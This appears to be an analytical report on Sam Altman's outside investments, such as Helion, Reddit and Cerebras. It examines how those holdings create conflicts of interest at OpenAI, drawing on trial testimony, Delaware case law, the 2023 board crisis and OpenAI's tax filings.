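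Helion could use the contract immediately in fundraising. The Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company brought it up in talks with investors about a funding round that would also raise the value of Altman's stake. Helion was then hoping to raise $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. On June 4, 2026, it announced that it had raised $465 million at $15.5 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital. Helion (2026) named more than a dozen investors, and OpenAI was not among them.

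It is hard to say how much of the increase came from OpenAI's contract. Helion also reported that Polaris was the first privately funded fusion machine to run on deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, and that it heated its fuel to more than 150 million degrees Celsius. Neither result means that the machine produces more electricity than it uses. Reuters' *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026) linked the round to surging demand for power from AI data centers. That demand has also helped energy companies that have no connection with Altman.

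Thrive and SoftBank, which also took part in Helion's funding round, are large investors in OpenAI, so they are not complete outsiders. But the round also included Lux Capital, Lightspeed and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor Company. Their participation is some evidence that the price was not just a favor to Altman. They would still have valued Helion partly for its customers, and its contract with OpenAI was for up to a thousand times as much power as its contract with Microsoft.

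### Reddit

OpenAI and Reddit announced a content partnership in May 2024, two months after Reddit went public. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading. The deal let OpenAI use Reddit's posts in ChatGPT and to train its models. GeekWire puts the deal's value at $200 million.

OpenAI would probably have wanted a deal with Reddit even if Altman had never owned a share, because the business case was strong. Reddit has a huge archive of people asking questions, answering them and arguing with each other, which is the kind of text AI developers want. Google had signed a similar license with Reddit earlier that year for a reported $60 million a year.

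Altman's part in the Reddit negotiation is harder to defend. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and said its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. At the trial, Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

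His testimony is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, because a chief operating officer can lead a negotiation that the chief executive attends. But someone who read only the announcement would probably have assumed Altman had stayed out of the talks. His seven years on Reddit's board presumably gave him some of the knowledge of the company that made him useful to OpenAI, but they also gave him a conflict of interest.

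Altman had a large financial interest in Reddit. If he already owned the 12.2 million shares he held that October, each $1 rise in Reddit's share price was worth $12.2 million to him. Delaware law would allow the arrangement he described if informed, disinterested directors approved the deal. Still, another executive could have handled the mediation and asked him for background as needed.

The license itself looks like an ordinary purchase. Comparing its annual price and the rights it gave OpenAI with those in Google's contract would help show whether OpenAI overpaid.

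### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Altman also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025, the Journal reported. He asked whether it wanted to build data centers in space with OpenAI, and proposed that OpenAI buy the company or become its controlling shareholder. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the family office. If OpenAI had bought the whole company, Hydrazine could have received cash or OpenAI shares for a stake that would otherwise be hard to sell.

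OpenAI had a weaker business case here than it had with Reddit. The main attraction of putting data centers in orbit is that solar panels there can get almost constant sunlight, but the equipment would have to survive a launch and would be very hard to repair. Altman called the idea "ridiculous" at an event in India in February 2026. According to the Journal, the remark surprised some people close to the negotiations because he had been involved in them.

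After the Journal asked about the talks in December, people close to OpenAI said the discussions were no longer active. Altman had just told employees to set other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Other people familiar with the matter said the companies continued to discuss a rocket-launch agreement in 2026 and that Altman was still interested. By the time the Journal published its article in April, the talks had led to no acquisition or launch contract, so OpenAI had neither gained nor lost much.

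Altman may have made the proposal to profit from the Hydrazine stake, but there are other possible explanations. Stoke hopes to compete with Musk's SpaceX, and the Journal presented the approach as part of the rivalry between Musk and Altman. That rivalry could also distort a business decision, but a list of Altman's holdings would not reveal it. He may also simply have thought that orbital data centers were worth exploring. If an OpenAI executive with no financial interest in Stoke had compared several launch companies, nobody would have needed to determine Altman's motive.

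OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, and said in January 2026 that the two would work together on AI. Brain-computer interfaces might one day let people use AI models faster than they can by typing or speaking, which would make a stake in an early developer useful to OpenAI. But the technology is far from being an ordinary product, so the investment is speculative.

If Altman owns no equity in Merge, as his spokesperson said, a higher valuation does not make him richer, and the investment is much less troubling than the one he proposed in Helion. But as a director of Merge and chief executive of OpenAI, he had duties to both the seller and the buyer when they agreed on a price. OpenAI could address this conflict by having people without ties to Merge negotiate and approve the investment.

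### Cerebras and Rain AI

Cerebras won by far the largest contract of any company on the exhibit, though Altman's holding in it, valued there at $3.2 million, is the smallest of the four with published values. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal, which Cerebras had announced in January 2026. In a prospectus dated the day after he questioned Altman, Cerebras described the deal as worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing systems, and the companies will design future models and hardware together.

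The exhibit may have understated the value of Altman's stake. Its figure of $3.2 million for his 89,373 shares works out to about $36 a share. In the prospectus, Cerebras valued its executives' unvested share units at $82.02 each on the same date, December 31, 2025. At that price, his shares were worth about $7.3 million, which is still a small fraction of the value of the contract or of his stake in Helion.

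OpenAI had good reasons to buy from Cerebras. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many separate chips, but Cerebras uses a whole wafer as one chip the size of a dinner plate. Data can move much faster within it than between separate chips, so AI models answer more quickly. Cerebras claims to run leading open-source models up to 15 times faster than leading systems based on graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use. Cerebras made this claim while selling shares, but Amazon's cloud business also entered a multi-year partnership with the company in March 2026 and plans to offer its systems to customers. The contract also made OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia.

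OpenAI also benefited from the rise in Cerebras's value. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the stock offering would give OpenAI a windfall that could eventually exceed $5 billion, about 180 times what Altman's shares were worth at the end of the first trading day. OpenAI stood to collect much more than Altman did from the value its business created for Cerebras, unlike with the proposed Helion investment.

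Altman would also have gained very little if OpenAI had overpaid Cerebras. His shares equal 0.3% of the 30 million that Cerebras sold in its offering, so he owns less than 0.3% of the company. If OpenAI overpaid by $100 million, his share of the excess would be less than $300,000, compared with about $31 million if it overpaid Helion by the same amount. Deals of this size deserve careful review whoever owns the supplier, but his stake is not a good reason to suspect this one.

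OpenAI's much earlier chip deal with the start-up Rain AI looks more like the 2024 Helion agreement. In 2019, the year Altman became chief executive, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. WIRED reported the letter in December 2023 and also reported that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. The start-up was trying to design chips that imitated features of the brain and used much less energy than existing ones.

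OpenAI had reason to encourage a possible source of cheaper computing, and the letter did not oblige it to buy anything. But Rain had no finished product to sell, and $51 million was a large potential order for such a young company, so the letter could have helped Rain raise money. Rain is not on the list of companies from the trial. The letter is minor compared with OpenAI's later contracts, but it shows that the overlap between Altman's investments and OpenAI's computing plans goes back to his first year as chief executive.

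### Stripe, Retro and the smaller companies

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) listed Stripe among the companies that Musk's lawyers raised in court. OpenAI's dealings with Stripe are the most ordinary of the group. OpenAI needed a company to collect payments from ChatGPT subscribers, and Stripe already did this for many internet companies. Altman's $633 million stake is about 1% of Stripe, so his share of any $100 million that OpenAI overpaid would be only around $1 million. OpenAI could also compare Stripe's fees with its competitors' fairly easily.

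OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, an anti-aging company in which Altman's stake was worth $258 million, is harder to judge. The two companies worked on an AI model that redesigns proteins involved in turning ordinary cells into stem cells. When MIT Technology Review reported on the project in January 2025, OpenAI said that Altman was not directly involved and that his investments did not influence its decisions.

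The project let OpenAI test its models on a difficult problem in biology with scientists who could check the results in a laboratory. But many companies could have offered something similar, and an association with OpenAI can help a small company hire scientists and raise money. It therefore matters why OpenAI chose Retro and who made that choice, since OpenAI could have given Altman's company an advantage without paying it anything.

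The remaining companies on the exhibit had smaller or more routine dealings with OpenAI. Humane was a customer that used OpenAI's models in a wearable device. A chief executive could favor a customer with a discount or early access to new models, but Humane's device failed commercially. Formation Bio joined OpenAI and the drug maker Sanofi in 2024 to develop AI software for drug development. Sanofi's participation gives some assurance that the project had a purpose beyond helping a company in Altman's portfolio. Degree, better known as Lattice, sells software for managing employees. Altman's brother Jack co-founded it, which adds a family tie to the financial one, but large employers routinely buy such software.

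In October 2025 OpenAI bought one of the nine companies, Software Applications, which had made an AI assistant for Apple's computers. OpenAI disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had held a passive investment in the company. It said that the head of ChatGPT and the chief executive of its applications division had led the purchase, and that independent board committees had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI was developing similar tools, so it had a clear use for the team and the product. It did not publish the price, so outsiders cannot work out how much the fund received.

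## How do shared investments affect the people who are meant to check the chief executive?

OpenAI usually answers questions about Altman's conflicts by saying that other people made or approved the decision. This is reassuring only if those people are willing to oppose him. A colleague, director or investor who profits from his other ventures has a reason to stay quiet, even without a stake in the deal under review.

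Suppose a director must vote on the $100 million supplier contract from the earlier example. He owns no shares in the supplier. He owns 0.1% of the company, so if it overpays by $10 million, he loses $10,000. Two years ago the chief executive let him invest $500,000 in a start-up she had founded, and his shares have since doubled in value. He hopes she will invite him to invest in her next one, where he expects to make another $500,000. If voting against the contract has a 10% chance of losing him that invitation, it costs him an expected $50,000, five times his loss from the overpayment.

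A disclosure form would probably cover his shares in the first start-up, but it would not cover the invitation he hopes to get, because nobody has offered him anything yet. That hope can influence him without the chief executive threatening him or even knowing about it.

### Greg Brockman

Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, is its president and chaired its board until November 2023. He testified on May 4, 2026, about a week before Altman. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), Altman gave Brockman a $10 million stake in Altman's family office in 2017. That year, Brockman, Musk and others at OpenAI considered whether to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit company, which could pay for more computing power.

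Altman mentioned the gift to Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, who told Musk. In an email read in court, Birchall wrote that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

Brockman also owns shares in Helion and Cerebras. According to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, he held the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the chipmaker, and he had argued for an acquisition or merger. That gave him his own conflict of interest, regardless of how he felt about Altman. When Musk's lawyers asked about the shares, he said he had told colleagues but not Musk, who was "sometimes hard to get a hold of."

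Musk's lawyers argued that these financial incentives led Brockman to support Altman and may have compromised his independence. When they pressed him on whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." When they asked about his OpenAI stake, worth nearly $30 billion, he said that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," according to Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk’s Lawyer Questions Brockman Over Nearly $30B OpenAI Stake*. An advisory jury later sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

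The gift mattered most when Altman made it, because OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no shares to give its staff. The $10 million could have been a large part of what Brockman earned from working there, though he had been chief technology officer of Stripe and may already have been rich. Altman may simply have wanted to keep a valuable colleague at a charity that couldn't match Google's pay. Even so, it would have been better for OpenAI's board to raise Brockman's pay, because he would then have had OpenAI, not Altman, to thank for the money.

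The OpenAI stake now matters far more to Brockman than the gift does. He told the court that he had not invested any of his own money in the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation investors accepted in March 2026. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, he would lose about $3.5 million through that stake, and he would gain overall only if he owned more than 3.5% of Helion. Unlike Altman, he therefore probably has a reason to oppose a bad contract with Helion.

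Brockman's OpenAI shares could give him a much larger financial interest in whether Altman stays as chief executive. If he thought Altman's departure would cut OpenAI's value by just 1%, he would expect to lose $300 million, thirty times the original value of the family-office stake. But if he came to believe that Altman was damaging the company, the same shares would give him a reason to want Altman gone.

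### SoftBank and Thrive Capital

Altman also has financial ties to some of OpenAI's largest investors. The Journal's April 2026 article in Mint reported that he asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. This account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the discussions. Helion (2025) confirms that Altman and a new investor, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, both invested in the $425 million round it announced that January.

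The timing is the main reason for concern, because SoftBank wanted a large stake in OpenAI and Altman could influence whether it got one and on what terms. An investor might agree to a small investment in Helion that it would otherwise have refused, and expect something in return. A 1% better price on a $40 billion investment is worth $400 million, almost as much as Helion raised in that entire round. OpenAI would have paid for any such favor, while Altman would have benefited from Helion's new funding.

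There is no public evidence of such an exchange, and SoftBank had ordinary reasons to invest. Lightspeed Venture Partners, another new investor, said it joined the round after extensive due diligence. Helion's valuation has nearly tripled since then, so the investment has done well on paper.

OpenAI's usual safeguards would have been of little use here. The Journal reported that Altman was recused from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment in Helion, so there was no decision to recuse him from and no contract for the directors to approve. The directors could have dealt with the problem only by requiring Altman to tell them when he asked OpenAI's prospective investors for money, or by forbidding him to ask.

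Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, became involved with Helion after OpenAI declined to invest. The article in Mint called Thrive a "loyal backer" of Altman. Thrive led a Helion funding round in June 2026. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported in September that the round had grown to $500 million, despite uncertainty over whether Helion can deliver electricity to Microsoft on time.

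Thrive and SoftBank now own parts of both OpenAI and Helion, so if OpenAI signed a contract that was too generous to Helion, each could recover some of its losses through its Helion stake. But their OpenAI stakes are probably worth much more to them, so neither would sensibly damage OpenAI to help Helion. If Thrive owned just 1% of OpenAI, that would be worth about $8.5 billion at the March valuation, while all the investors in Helion's latest round together put in $500 million. SoftBank committed another $30 billion to OpenAI in 2026, according to The Information. That is more than 30 times what Helion raised in its last two rounds.

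The more realistic worry is that investors want to stay on good terms with Altman, who can help them get into OpenAI's next round or one of his other companies. This matters less when places are easier to get, because a company that has to look harder for money is easier for its investors to question about the chief executive's holdings. In late 2026 OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor appetite, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). SoftBank is also investing in that round.

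Shared investments have not kept every OpenAI shareholder from criticizing Altman, though the critics spoke only in private. According to the Journal's sources, some shareholders questioned whether he should lead the company through a stock offering and suggested Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, as a possible successor. OpenAI's largest investors said they supported Altman, and Taylor said he saw every day why Altman was "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

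Helion's investors also show why a shared investment is weak evidence of loyalty to Altman. One of them is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has funded a large amount of research on the dangers of advanced AI. Few people would call it an ally of Altman just because both own shares in Helion.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Microsoft and Amazon both invest in OpenAI and sell it computing power. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends directly on serving customers) goes to related parties such as Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Outsiders can't check the figure against OpenAI's filing for a stock offering, which it submitted confidentially on June 8, 2026, before the article appeared.

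Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny to both OpenAI's related-party transactions and Altman's investments. The 72% is not necessarily money going to insiders' private businesses, because accountants also call a company a related party when it owns enough of another to influence it significantly. OpenAI buys much of its computing, one of its biggest costs, from Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI's stock after the reorganization, so those purchases can be related-party transactions even if Altman has no stake in Microsoft.

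Microsoft still has a conflicting interest. If OpenAI overpaid Microsoft by $100 million, Microsoft would lose $27 million as a 27% owner of OpenAI and gain $100 million as the seller, so it is a poor judge of what OpenAI should pay for Microsoft's services. But Microsoft's managers are supposed to work for Microsoft, and everyone at OpenAI knows that. When an OpenAI director has a private reason to please Altman, the other directors may not know about it, and they may count on that director's vote as an independent check.

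Investors that sell computing power to OpenAI can also be weak critics of how fast it spends. They have less reason than an ordinary shareholder to object if OpenAI plans to double its purchases of computing power. Amazon is a partial exception because it has some control over how much money OpenAI has to spend. According to The Information, Amazon committed $50 billion but paid only $15 billion at first, and the rest depends partly on when OpenAI goes public.

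### Directors with AI businesses of their own

Several OpenAI directors have had AI businesses or investments that the company's decisions could help or hurt. They handled these conflicts of interest in different ways.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts with AI companies that he and Greylock were investing in. A year earlier he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a chatbot. Leaving the board ended the conflict, but OpenAI lost an experienced director. Two other directors also left that year, so only six remained in November, when four of them voted to fire Altman.

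Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board. He runs Quora, a question-and-answer site. Quora owns Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, and is therefore both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. In early November 2023, OpenAI announced custom versions of ChatGPT that resembled the bots people could already make on Poe. Eleven days later, D'Angelo was one of the four directors who fired Altman.

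The timing led some people to speculate that D'Angelo was protecting his own business. But none of the three directors who voted with him ran a chatbot company, and the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. D'Angelo's vote also shows that a financial tie doesn't guarantee loyalty, since Y Combinator had invested in Quora in 2014, the year Altman became the accelerator's president.

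Bret Taylor became OpenAI's chair after Altman's return. He also co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells businesses AI agents for customer service. Sierra uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI sells tools that let businesses build their own agents. Taylor has said that he recuses himself where the two companies' interests overlap. Recusal works well for a specific decision, such as what price to charge Sierra, but less well for OpenAI's general strategy. Almost any decision about selling AI to businesses could affect Sierra, and if Taylor recused himself from all of them, he would miss much of his job as chair.

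For Taylor, the larger problem may be that Altman's decisions affect Sierra while Taylor's board decides whether to keep Altman. Early access to a new model or a delay in launching a competing product could be worth a lot to Sierra. Altman might never offer such favors, but the board would be wise to have someone other than Altman decide how OpenAI treats companies that its directors run.

### Would a court call these people independent?

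Defenders can fairly say that these networks are normal in venture capital. Investors often hear about good companies from people they have made money with before, and they trust a founder more if they have watched him work. Altman's portfolio is so large that any large technology investor is likely to share a few holdings with him. The directors are also useful partly because of their businesses. Taylor and D'Angelo know what companies that buy AI models need, which is hard to learn from board papers.

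Delaware's courts accept much of this defense. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's media company, the state's Supreme Court held that being friends with Stewart and moving in the same business circles were not enough to make a director dependent on her. A stockholder had to give reasons to think a director would rather risk his reputation than his relationship with Stewart.

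The same court was more concerned by a network of investments in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a case about the online game maker Zynga. Two of Zynga's directors were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that owned about 9% of Zynga and had also invested in a company co-founded by the wife of Mark Pincus, Zynga's controlling stockholder. The court saw nothing wrong with such relationships, but it thought that people who profit from working together would be reluctant to act against each other, and it found reason to doubt the two partners' independence. It also considered that Zynga's own board had not classified them as independent under stock exchange rules.

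In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, partly because directors who had approved it were too close to him. Two of them had invested in several of his other companies. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 without deciding whether the judge had been right about the directors.

By these standards, a gift of $10 million from Altman would have been a good reason to doubt Brockman's independence in 2017. It would be weaker evidence today, because courts ask whether a benefit matters to the particular person, and Brockman now has almost $30 billion in OpenAI stock. A court would consider how much Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies depend on OpenAI and whether Altman personally controls the terms. Having an AI business would not by itself disqualify either of them from voting on a contract with Helion.

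SoftBank and Thrive are in a different position, because investors who don't control a company are generally free to vote in their own interest. But if OpenAI asked its stockholders to approve the Helion contract, only the votes of those with no material interest in it would count under Delaware law. Both firms own Helion shares, so their votes could well be excluded.

A board can have both expertise and independence if it hears from directors who know the industry and leaves the vote to others, so the defense is weakest where it suggests that a company must choose between them. When OpenAI's reorganization closed, its directors included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Neither made a career of investing in start-ups. To vote on a contract with Helion, OpenAI needs only a few directors like them,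 provided they get good advice and have no financial ties to Altman.

A stock market listing could give OpenAI's directors the added presumption of independence that the court applied in *Ayers v. Foley*. OpenAI has delayed its offering, according to Nairametrics, so its directors do not yet have that presumption.

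## What did OpenAI's boards know, and what rules did they adopt?

Even a director with no ties to Altman cannot review a conflict she does not know about. Some of the directors who fired him in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments, and the board that replaced them promised stricter rules. OpenAI has only outlined those rules, and most of the detail comes from the nonprofit's tax returns.

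### What the directors knew in 2023

By June 2023, six directors remained, three of whom worked for the company: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy center. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, these three were unpaid and spent about three hours a week working as directors. They therefore depended heavily on what Altman and his staff told them.

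OpenAI's directors could have known about some of Altman's holdings. His investment in Helion and his years on Reddit's board were public, and by his own account he had recommended Helion to the directors. But according to the Journal's article in Mint, the directors worried about how little they knew of his other investments. Some of those who fired him felt they couldn't tell how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, because he had not disclosed enough about his start-ups.

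Partial disclosure is a practical problem when the chief executive has invested in several hundred start-ups. If OpenAI's staff propose a contract with a small data company, a director who has heard only of his five largest investments has no reason to ask whether he owns part of it. She has to rely on him to remember the stake and mention it.

OpenAI told the tax authorities that in 2023 it had a written conflict of interest policy and required directors and officers to disclose every year any interests that could give rise to conflicts. This statement and the directors' complaint can both be accurate. An executive might reasonably leave out a start-up that has no dealings with OpenAI, and the start-up might become a supplier six months later. The statement also covers only what OpenAI required, not what directors and officers disclosed.

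OpenAI's definition of a disinterested director as one without equity in the company may have made the gap easier to miss. That test makes sense if the main worry is that directors will put OpenAI's profits before its mission, but it doesn't identify the conflict of a director who owns a third of a company that wants to sell OpenAI electricity.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner has said, as one specific example, that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and its $175 million came from outside investors such as Microsoft. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it.

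Whoever controls a venture fund decides which companies get its money and usually keeps about 20% of the profits. If a $175 million fund doubled in value, that share would be $35 million. OpenAI said that Altman had not invested his own money in the fund or benefited from it financially. It also said that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to start, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. A securities filing dated March 29, 2024, showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

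In a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that a director learned of the problem in the summer of 2023, after overhearing a dinner-party conversation about where the fund's profits went. The directors found out who owned the fund only after asking questions.

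Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to an outside review of Altman's removal but did not address the fund in his statement.

If Altman received nothing from the fund, he had little financial reason to favor its companies, and his ownership was a much smaller conflict than his stake in Helion. But he still legally controlled $175 million of other people's money, invested under OpenAI's name in companies that could get early access to its models. He also still owned the fund on the day the board fired him. OpenAI's explanation covers how the arrangement began, but not why it lasted almost three years. It also doesn't answer Toner's main complaint, that Altman had not told the directors.

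### The part that holdings played in Altman's removal

When the board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, it accused him of a lack of candor but gave no examples. The Journal has since reported that his potential conflicts of interest contributed to the decision. The removal also had other causes, including senior executives' complaints about how he ran the company.

Citing a person familiar with the matter, Bloomberg also reported that month that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern investors for a new chip company, and that Sutskever and his allies on the board objected to his use of OpenAI's name to raise money for new ventures. A disclosure form that asks only about existing investments would not have covered a company he had not yet founded.

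It is difficult to say how much any of this contributed to Altman's firing. Toner mentioned the fund as one of several examples of Altman withholding information, and the directors may not all have given it the same weight. They could also have lost trust in him because he didn't disclose the fund, even if they had no objection to the investment itself. The directors could have asked Altman for a complete list of his investments and fired him only if he refused, but there is no public record that they asked.

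### The WilmerHale review

Altman returned as chief executive within days, and a new board took over on November 29. Its first members were Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one who had served on the old board. On December 8 a special committee led by Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

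OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. It found that the board had acted within its authority, but quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board expressed full confidence in him.

The summary does not mention Altman's outside holdings or the Startup Fund. It rules out several causes, including concerns about product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances, but not concerns about Altman's personal finances. It neither confirms nor contradicts Toner's account of the fund. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, which is evidence that the directors sincerely doubted Altman's candor, but not necessarily that they were right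 to.

Some directors believed that Altman had disclosed too little, but according to the summary of WilmerHale's review, they never gave him a proper opportunity to fill the gaps. If that is right, they might have learned more about his investments by keeping him on for another month and insisting on answers.

### The rules of March 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced on March 8 that Altman would rejoin the board and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo would join as new directors. The board also said it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created additional committees. It did not say what it had changed in the conflict of interest policy.

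The hotline could catch conflicts that a disclosure form misses, because an employee who recognizes a supplier as one of the chief executive's investments can report it even if the chief executive forgot to. The employees who reportedly avoided the Slack channel about Helion because they feared a lawsuit might have been more willing to use an anonymous hotline, though there is no public record of whether anyone did.

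According to the Journal's article in Mint, the new board also said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, says that its conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and officers to disclose potential conflicts. Each year they must also confirm that they are complying with the policy and fill in a disclosure form. The audit committee, which consists only of independent directors, oversees how OpenAI applies the policy.

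The return for 2023 described a much weaker procedure. The nonprofit's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions. The secretary, Chris Clark, worked about 30 hours a week for OpenAI's related companies, so he may well have reported to Altman, directly or indirectly. A committee that can recommend firing the chief executive can press him about an undisclosed investment much more easily than an employee can.

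This comparison is the best public evidence of what OpenAI meant by "strengthening" the policy. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI said it had required annual disclosures in 2023 as well, and its lawyers may have written a fuller answer the second time.

When Jin, Dotan and Hagey investigated Altman's investments for the Journal in 2024, Taylor said that Altman had consistently followed OpenAI's policies and been transparent about his investments. As chair, Taylor was in a good position to know, but he spoke before most of the Helion dealings took place. How reassuring his statement is also depends on what the policy required. If it required only the narrow recusal that Altman described in court, Altman could have followed it while proposing the Helion investment. If it also barred him from proposing the deal, either he broke the policy or the Journal's account is wrong.

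### What the tax returns show

American charities file a public annual return, Form 990, that includes questions about conflict policies and dealings with insiders. OpenAI gave these answers for the two years on either side of the new policy.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written conflict of interest policy | Yes | Yes |
| Annual disclosure required | Yes | Yes |
| Method of enforcement | Yearly reminder from the secretary | Yearly disclosure form, with oversight by the audit committee |
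| Directors at year-end | 3, all independent | 9, of whom 8 independent |
| Reportable business with insiders or companies they control | No | No |
| Policy available to the public | Only if the law requires it | Only if the law requires it |

OpenAI answered no to every question about business with insiders where a yes would have required it to describe the transactions on an attachment called Schedule L. Those answers may look surprising given the deals with Reddit, Stripe and Helion.

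Those answers can be correct because the questions cover only the nonprofit's own transactions. OpenAI does business through for-profit companies, so a contract between one of them and Reddit is not the nonprofit's transaction. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and spent $7.8 million, mostly on grants. The investment Altman reportedly proposed in Helion was 64 times that amount.

Even if the nonprofit had signed the Helion contract itself, it might not have had to report the deal. This part of the form uses the same 35% threshold as the tax on excess benefits, and Altman's stake in Helion falls below it. Insiders' stakes count together, so Brockman's could push the total over the threshold, but its size is not public.

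OpenAI also answered no on its tax return when asked whether any of its directors or officers had a family or business relationship with another. Brockman sat on the board with Altman for most of 2023 and owned part of Altman's family fund. But the instructions generally count shared ownership of a business only if each person is an officer or director of it or owns more than 10% of it. A stake of 10% or less in Hydrazine would not have to appear on the return, however valuable it was to Brockman.

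The returns also don't mention the Startup Fund in either year. OpenAI must list the organizations it controls, so the fund's absence is consistent with the reports that Altman, and then Hathaway, controlled it.

Charity filings are more useful when the nonprofit itself deals with an insider. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption showed that its early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. The loan was a transaction with a director that the public could learn about, although a founder who lends money to a new charity is usually doing it a favor. By the end of 2023, OpenAI reported no remaining debts to insiders.

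Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, has cautioned that the tax forms are poorly suited to capturing OpenAI's activities (WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The form was designed for charities that do most of their work themselves. Mittendorf was discussing whether OpenAI serves its charitable mission, but the same difficulty applies to conflicts of interest.

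Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, reports that the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The quoted report does not cover the Foundation's answers about conflicts on its 2025 return or any transactions with insiders.

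Those answers will matter more as the Foundation gives away more money. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, partly for life science and health research. Altman owns a large stake in Retro Biosciences, a company in that field. There is no evidence that the Foundation has funded Retro. If it did, the 35% threshold would again help determine whether the grant appeared on Schedule L.

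### What an outsider still cannot learn

In earlier tax filings, OpenAI said that members of the public could see its conflict of interest policy on request. When WIRED asked for the policy in December 2023, OpenAI declined, saying that it had not distributed such internal documents since 2022. According to the Journal, OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of the strengthened policy by April 2026. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee requested the policy and the audit committee's records.

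The IRS publishes a sample policy for new charities, which gives some idea of what OpenAI's might contain. A person with a conflict must disclose it and may give a presentation to the board, but must then leave while the others discuss the deal and vote. If appropriate, the chair asks someone disinterested to look into alternatives. Altman could have pitched Helion to the board under these rules. OpenAI's own policy might be stricter or looser.

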